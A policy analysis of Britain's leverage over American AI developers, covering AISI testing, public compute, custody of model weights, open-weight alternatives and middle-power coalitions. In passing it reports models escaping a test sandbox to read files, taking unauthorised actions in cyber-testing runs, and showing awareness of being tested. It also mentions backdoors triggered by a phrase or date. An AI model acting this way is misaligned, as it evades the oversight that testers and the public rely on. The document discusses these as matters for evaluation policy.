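OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023 and had more than 100 staff there by mid-2025. Anthropic has a London office too. Both could move more easily than DeepMind, though they would lose some good people.

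Britain's supply of researchers attracts American labs, but the government can't stop graduates from working for them. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told PoliticsHome that talent, universities and startups "are not enough" and that Britain must build technologies other countries depend on.

### Customers, contracts and electricity

The digital services tax gives a rough idea of what the British market is worth to large technology companies. The 2% tax raises £800 million a year, which implies about £40 billion in taxable revenue. That revenue comes from search engines, social networks and marketplaces, so the figure is a better guide to Google's stake in Britain than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. In 2025 OpenAI counted Britain among its top three markets for paying subscribers.

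Government contracts are much smaller. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to provide ChatGPT to 2,500 officials. Even at a hypothetical £500 per person, that would bring OpenAI only £1.25 million a year. A government contract also reassures cautious private buyers, but OpenAI could easily afford to lose this one.

Britain's best threat is probably to shut out a single American developer. If its rivals have models of similar quality, a British hospital can switch to one of them at modest cost, and the excluded company loses customers to its competitors. A threat to shut out every American developer would not be credible, because British businesses would lose tools they use every day. Britain's threat therefore works when only one company refuses to be tested, but fails when the White House asks them all to refuse.

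Land and electricity give Britain even less leverage, because grid connections are scarce and OpenAI and Microsoft both stepped back from British projects in 2026 before any minister had threatened them.

### Could American and private testers replace AISI?

CAISI already works with the main American developers. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). When Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards in June, it had CAISI researchers test the new filter. Anthropic needed CAISI's endorsement most because the US government would decide when the model could return.

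Private testers can do part of AISI's work too. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can act and copy themselves without human help. Apollo Research, a London company, tests models for deception. According to Forkast, when GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length, Apollo found signs in 41.1% of samples that the model knew it was being tested.

The release of Mythos 5.1 is the strongest evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic released it to selected customers with some tests from another outside partner but none from AISI. That partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. A developer can therefore launch a model without AISI and still say that outsiders have examined it, though this doesn't show that the other tests were as good as AISI's.

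AISI's security failure in July also made it less attractive. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some of its external hacking evaluations afterwards, though the company also blamed the model's behaviour.

A developer that dislikes a private tester's findings can choose another tester. Private testers also lack routine access to state secrets, and a foreign government may be less willing to rely on them than on another government. CAISI has that access, but it belongs to an administration that has its own disputes with the developers.

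### The value of a tester outside American politics

Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. About two months later, the White House was preparing a way for agencies to get around that decision, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to the company's newest models. A developer treated like this has good reason to want a second opinion from a government outside the dispute.

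Foreign customers may want independent assessments too. CEPA says governments do not want to rely on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments. After AISI evaluated Claude Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from its work (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

The companies' actions that autumn partly support this argument. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about a month after the White House reportedly dropped its request. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the contents list of the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a launch, which includes a section on AISI's testing and a report from METR. OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November. No law required either company to return to AISI, so both apparently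 still saw some value in British tests when American ones were available.

Anthropic also kept working on the July incident. On 23 October it published its own analysis of the model's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside AISI's. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The company could have put all the blame on AISI for connecting the test to the internet. But AISI had already made the incident public, so Anthropic risked less by being candid than it might seem.

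Neither company publicly opposed the September request, and both declined to comment on it, according to Stan. They seem to want British testing when it causes them little trouble, but not enough to fight the White House over it. Even a willing developer may be unable to give Britain what it wants, because Washington reportedly has to approve which partners get early access to the strongest models (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

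AISI can't trade its endorsement for access either. If it softened a finding to get access, other governments would soon have no reason to trust its favourable reports. The endorsement is valuable to a company partly because the company can't be sure of getting it.

Britain could try to build something with fewer substitutes. Milton proposes AI verification tools, which could prove what a data centre is computing without revealing its secrets. He estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on them full time and that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. His company sells this kind of work, so the estimate deserves some caution. Success would not make Britain immune to pressure. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, yet it restricted sales to China after American lobbying.

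### A data centre and a team of testers

Suppose a developer plans a £2 billion data centre in Britain but could build the same centre in Norway by the same date for £2.1 billion. A British refusal would then cost the developer £100 million.

Suppose the developer's next model has a serious flaw that would cost £1 billion in lost sales and repairs if the model launched with it. A second independent tester with a 60% success rate would cut the chance that every tester misses the flaw from 40% to 16%. If AISI's help does the same, it is worth £240 million on average, so losing the small team would hurt the developer more than losing the huge building.

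The result depends on how different AISI's tests are. If the other testers would catch nearly everything AISI catches, its help might only reduce the risk from 40% to 35%. That help would then be worth £50 million, half as much as the site. The site could also be worth more. If no other country had electricity to spare, and waiting a year cost the developer £1 billion, a British refusal would cost it ten times as much as before. Uranium ore gave Britain leverage in 1947 for the same reason.

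## Would owning compute or joining other middle powers give more say?

Britain has nothing to offer in AI as scarce as its uranium ore was in 1947. People who want to strengthen its position usually recommend either owning more of the compute it relies on or bargaining together with other middle powers.

### What a public machine can do

More public compute would help AISI study open-weight models. Its staff could run long, compute-heavy tests without asking a developer for tokens. They could retrain a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or record its internal workings as it answers, which a company's online service rarely allows.

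Public compute could also keep some services going if closed models became unavailable. Isambard-AI, for example, could run a model with a trillion weights, which takes up about 500 gigabytes if engineers compress each weight to half a byte. Eight of the machine's chips, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory, could hold one copy and leave room for users' conversations. By a rough calculation, the whole machine could run about 680 copies, and if each served 50 people at a time, 34,000 people could use the model at once. That might cover the most urgent work of hospitals and ministries, but not the needs of British business, and all research on the machine would have to stop.

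More hardware would not give Britain access to closed models, because the developers would still hold the weights. It also would not give ministers a say over training abroad, because a laboratory in California can train models without British hardware or permission.

### What governments plan to build

In 2025 the British government committed £1 billion to its plan to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Particle.news' *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan* lists £100 million for chips in public data centres, £100 million for new kinds of AI hardware, and £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies.

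A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June 2026 that it would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", as RUSI noted. The model's cost and completion date are unclear. Defence contractors may not need a model that rivals the best American ones, only one that nobody can take away from them. They could get that far more cheaply by adapting an open-weight model.

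The European Union has the largest plan, for up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres) at about €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 AI chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three. The gigafactories would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI centres, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

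For comparison, in 2025 OpenAI and its partners planned their campus at Abilene, Texas, for about 400,000 Nvidia chips and 1.2 gigawatts of power, more than half the capacity of all the data centres now running in Britain. Oracle reportedly expected to spend about $40 billion on the chips alone, more than the budget of about $34 billion for all seven gigafactories.

| Site or plan | AI chips | Status |
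|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | Running |
| Japan's Noetra project | About 27,500 | Planned |
| One EU gigafactory | At least 75,000 or 100,000 | Call for bids open |
| Britain's twentyfold expansion | Equivalent to about 110,000 of Isambard-AI's | Due by 2030 |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus | About 400,000 | As planned in 2025 |
| All seven EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 | First sites due around mid-2028 |

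The numbers are only a rough guide, because newer chips do much more work than older ones.

The headline figure also makes the European plan look more certain than it is. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the European Commission had received none and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission has since moved the deadline again, to 30 December. The two extensions suggest that companies have doubts about the terms, although bidders for large contracts often wait until the last moment.

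Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that under those terms, the companies must finance the buildings and machines themselves, and in return public authorities promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on a budget its members have yet to agree. To fill the remaining capacity, the sites may sign up American cloud companies as major customers, and the rules on European control may not cover the services those companies run there. A project meant to reduce dependence on American firms could therefore end up relying on them for income. It will also rely on them for chips, since a Commission official's slides put Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100% (Ceccarelli (2026), in *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*).

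Britain does not need as much compute as Abilene to test models or keep essential services running. But £1 billion would also fund AISI at its 2025 budget for about 15 years. If ministers mainly want to know whether American models are dangerous, extra money is probably better spent on skilled testers than on chips.

### Keeping a closed model's weights in Britain

A public machine would be more useful if a developer agreed to put the weights of a closed model on it. A developer will sometimes do this, at least for its own government. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the US nuclear laboratory in Los Alamos.

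With a copy of the model's weights in Bristol, AISI could check that the public was getting the same weights it had tested, and could run tests for as long as it liked. Britain's independence would depend on who held the decryption key. If the developer released the key for each session, it could end the testing within minutes, by choice or on Washington's orders. If Britain held the key, it could keep using the model after a cut-off, much as the Royal Navy could still fire the missiles already on its submarines. The developer would then have to trust British security completely.

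The American government would also need to agree. Sending the weights to Bristol would plainly be an export, though it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's questions over the internet counts as one. A rule that Joe Biden's administration published in January 2025 would have required licences to export the most powerful closed weights, but exempted close allies, including Britain. Trump's administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

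A single copy would fall behind the frontier within months, so an agreement would have to cover later models too. The best time to ask for such an agreement is probably when a developer wants something, such as a large government contract or a scarce grid connection.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Britain can already download open-weight models, and their value as an outside option depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. Three recent estimates differ:

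- AISI's figure for hacking, based on two Chinese models, was four to seven months.
- Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

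The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Raschka used scores from a broad set of benchmarks, while AISI and Epoch AI looked at hacking, where closed models seem to have a larger lead. Raschka's estimate is also the latest, and one strong release can shorten the gap immediately. Developers can also train their models to do well on public benchmarks, which is harder with tests that AISI keeps secret. All three estimates compare released models, so they leave out any stronger ones that companies keep private.

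A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A model three months behind could then complete tasks about 60% as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind only about 30% as long.

Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". When the gap is small, an American threat to cut off access is much weaker. The worst case for middle powers is fast progress with a growing gap, because the United States would then have both the means and a motive to restrict its best models. They advise middle powers to control something that AI supply chains cannot do without, which they consider useful in almost any future, but Britain does not yet have such control.

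Relying on Chinese models also has risks. Chinese companies have no obligation to publish their next models, and if they stopped, the copies Britain already had would soon be out of date. A developer could also train a model to behave well until a particular phrase or date appeared in its input, and nobody can yet rule this out by examining the weights. A ministry could reduce this risk by keeping the model off the internet and limiting what it could do, or by choosing an American open-weight model and accepting a longer lag behind the frontier.

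A model a few months old is a good substitute for the newest one in most office work, so British ministers should probably worry less than they do about losing access for that purpose. AISI, however, can't substitute an older model, because its main job is to test the newest closed ones.

### What middle powers have agreed so far

Ten governments, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members have tested open-weight models together, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1, which let them compare methods without a company's permission. Because the United States is a member, the network is not a coalition of middle powers. It also gives no member a right to see closed models.

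In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, offered to work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. She promised to publish advice that July on testing models, and said the work should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, according to ARY News. In May AISI agreed to work more closely with its Australian counterpart, and on 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. These agreements make it easier to share methods and staff, but they do not commit anyone to act together if a developer refuses a test.

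President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

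Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft all signed the Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten commitments grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. Companies evidently find it easy to sign general promises, so a better test would be whether they accepted a deadline for giving testers a model.

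### Burnham's plan for the G20

In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. By 22 September 2026, Andy Burnham had announced that he wanted the group's members to agree on an AI compact and had offered Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

The letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated 29 November, made the plan more urgent. They warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They thought AI could advance beyond human control, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times reported that Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day and conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit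 in November 2027.

The plan, known as the "Manchester Compact", calls for people to be able to intervene in what AI does, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The independent checks would matter most to Britain, because if a G20 text endorsed them, a British testing law would be harder to attack as a barrier to American trade.

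Britain will have difficulty getting that text. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any wording they disliked, and its declarations are not legally binding, so either could later ignore what was left. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both countries' support. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

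An earlier paper from Chatham House (2026) was even more pessimistic, calling international coordination on AI "close to impossible" under present conditions. It predicted that progress would come only after a crisis and advised governments to prepare for one. If so, the compact could still be useful as a draft for governments to adopt quickly after a crisis.

### A shared condition of sale

A smaller group of countries could act without waiting for Washington and Beijing. Its members could refuse to let a frontier model into their markets until one of their institutes had tested it. In the earlier invented example, the company would rather keep its model out of Britain for six months, which cost £600 million, than delay its worldwide launch by two weeks, which cost £1.5 billion. If a coalition's markets brought in £300 million a month, three times as much as Britain alone, staying out of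 them for six months would cost £1.8 billion, and the company would do better to wait for the test. Waiting becomes the less costly option when the coalition's markets bring in more than £250 million a month, so Britain would need partners where the company's combined sales were just over one and a half times its sales in Britain.

The combined economies of France, Germany and Canada are more than twice the size of Britain's. But EU law already governs general-purpose AI models, so France and Germany probably could not impose a separate test for selling them. Britain would have to deal with the EU as a whole or limit the test to models that governments buy.

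Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) favours government purchasing. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their spending in certain fields, such as telecoms and critical infrastructure, to AI systems that meet common conditions. Britain could join later. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services of all kinds, 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories. The proposal mainly aims to build an industry, but the same contracts could require safety testing.

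Countries could also pool their testing. Several institutes could share the months of work that go into building a range such as Zero Energy, and a developer would deal with one team of testers instead of five. If members also agreed that a model withheld from one institute would fail the test in every member country, Washington could no longer single out AISI with so few consequences. But each extra government with early access increases the risk of leaks, so developers might give the group less access than they now give AISI.

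Some joint work needs no access to secret models. Milton suggests using Isambard-AI to test ways of checking what a data centre is computing. In 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to test whether a country could prove it was keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets. Similar experiments with data centres could make a future agreement between the United States and China easier to verify. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* also describes middle powers as possible neutral verifiers. The foundation offered about $10 million for work on their role.

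### Retaliation and rivalry

The United States might well punish such a coalition. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use military ties to discourage countries from joining. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that Britain has joined. Under the draft, members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Its likely target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a testing club of American allies.

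The Netherlands and South Korea could also retaliate. American chip production depends on Dutch machines and South Korean memory, so a long dispute with those countries would hurt the United States too. Britain would be safer in a group with them than alone, but it would need them to take risks over a testing rule that might matter less to them than their exports.

The members would also compete with one another. European governments argue over who will host data centres and whose companies will win the contracts, while Japan and South Korea distrust each other over sharing technology. Some proposals could make dependence worse. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, objects to offering American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks in exchange for access to their models (Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*). Her objection is sound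 when the access is only a promise, because the data centre would remain under American control after the promise lapsed.

### How Europe built an alternative to GPS

Europe has pooled resources before to escape dependence on an American technology. The US military runs the satellite navigation system GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. EU ministers approved a rival, Galileo, in March 2002. The Pentagon had lobbied against it, fearing interference with a new military signal. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, when Europe agreed to change Galileo's signal. Most phones now use both systems together.

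Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, was supposed to be ready in 2008 for a little over €3 billion, with private investors paying much of the bill. Governments quarrelled over contracts, the private consortium collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers took over the funding. The first services began in December 2016, and by 2020 the cost had reached about €10 billion. Europe did get a system that the United States could not switch off, though it still needed American rockets to launch some of the satellites in 2024.

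The eight-year delay did limited damage because GPS kept working in the meantime, and a position fix was as useful in 2016 as it would have been in 2008. A European frontier model that arrived eight years late would be obsolete. Pooled testing carries less risk of delay, since the institutes already exist and could start with models that are available now.

Britain paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and British companies built important parts of the satellites. When Britain decided to leave the EU, rules for outsiders that it had helped write kept its companies out of the most sensitive contracts and denied its armed forces guaranteed access to the encrypted signal for governments. Theresa May's government gave up on that signal in 2018 and considered building a British system for £3 billion to £5 billion. Boris Johnson's government abandoned the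 idea in 2020, and British forces went on relying on GPS.

The gigafactories could raise the same problem. They will serve users in countries that take part in EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Britain joined EuroHPC in 2024, but only for part of the programme, so it is unclear whether British users will qualify. Before putting money into a shared European project, a British government would want the founding agreement to give it a right of access that did not depend on EU membership.
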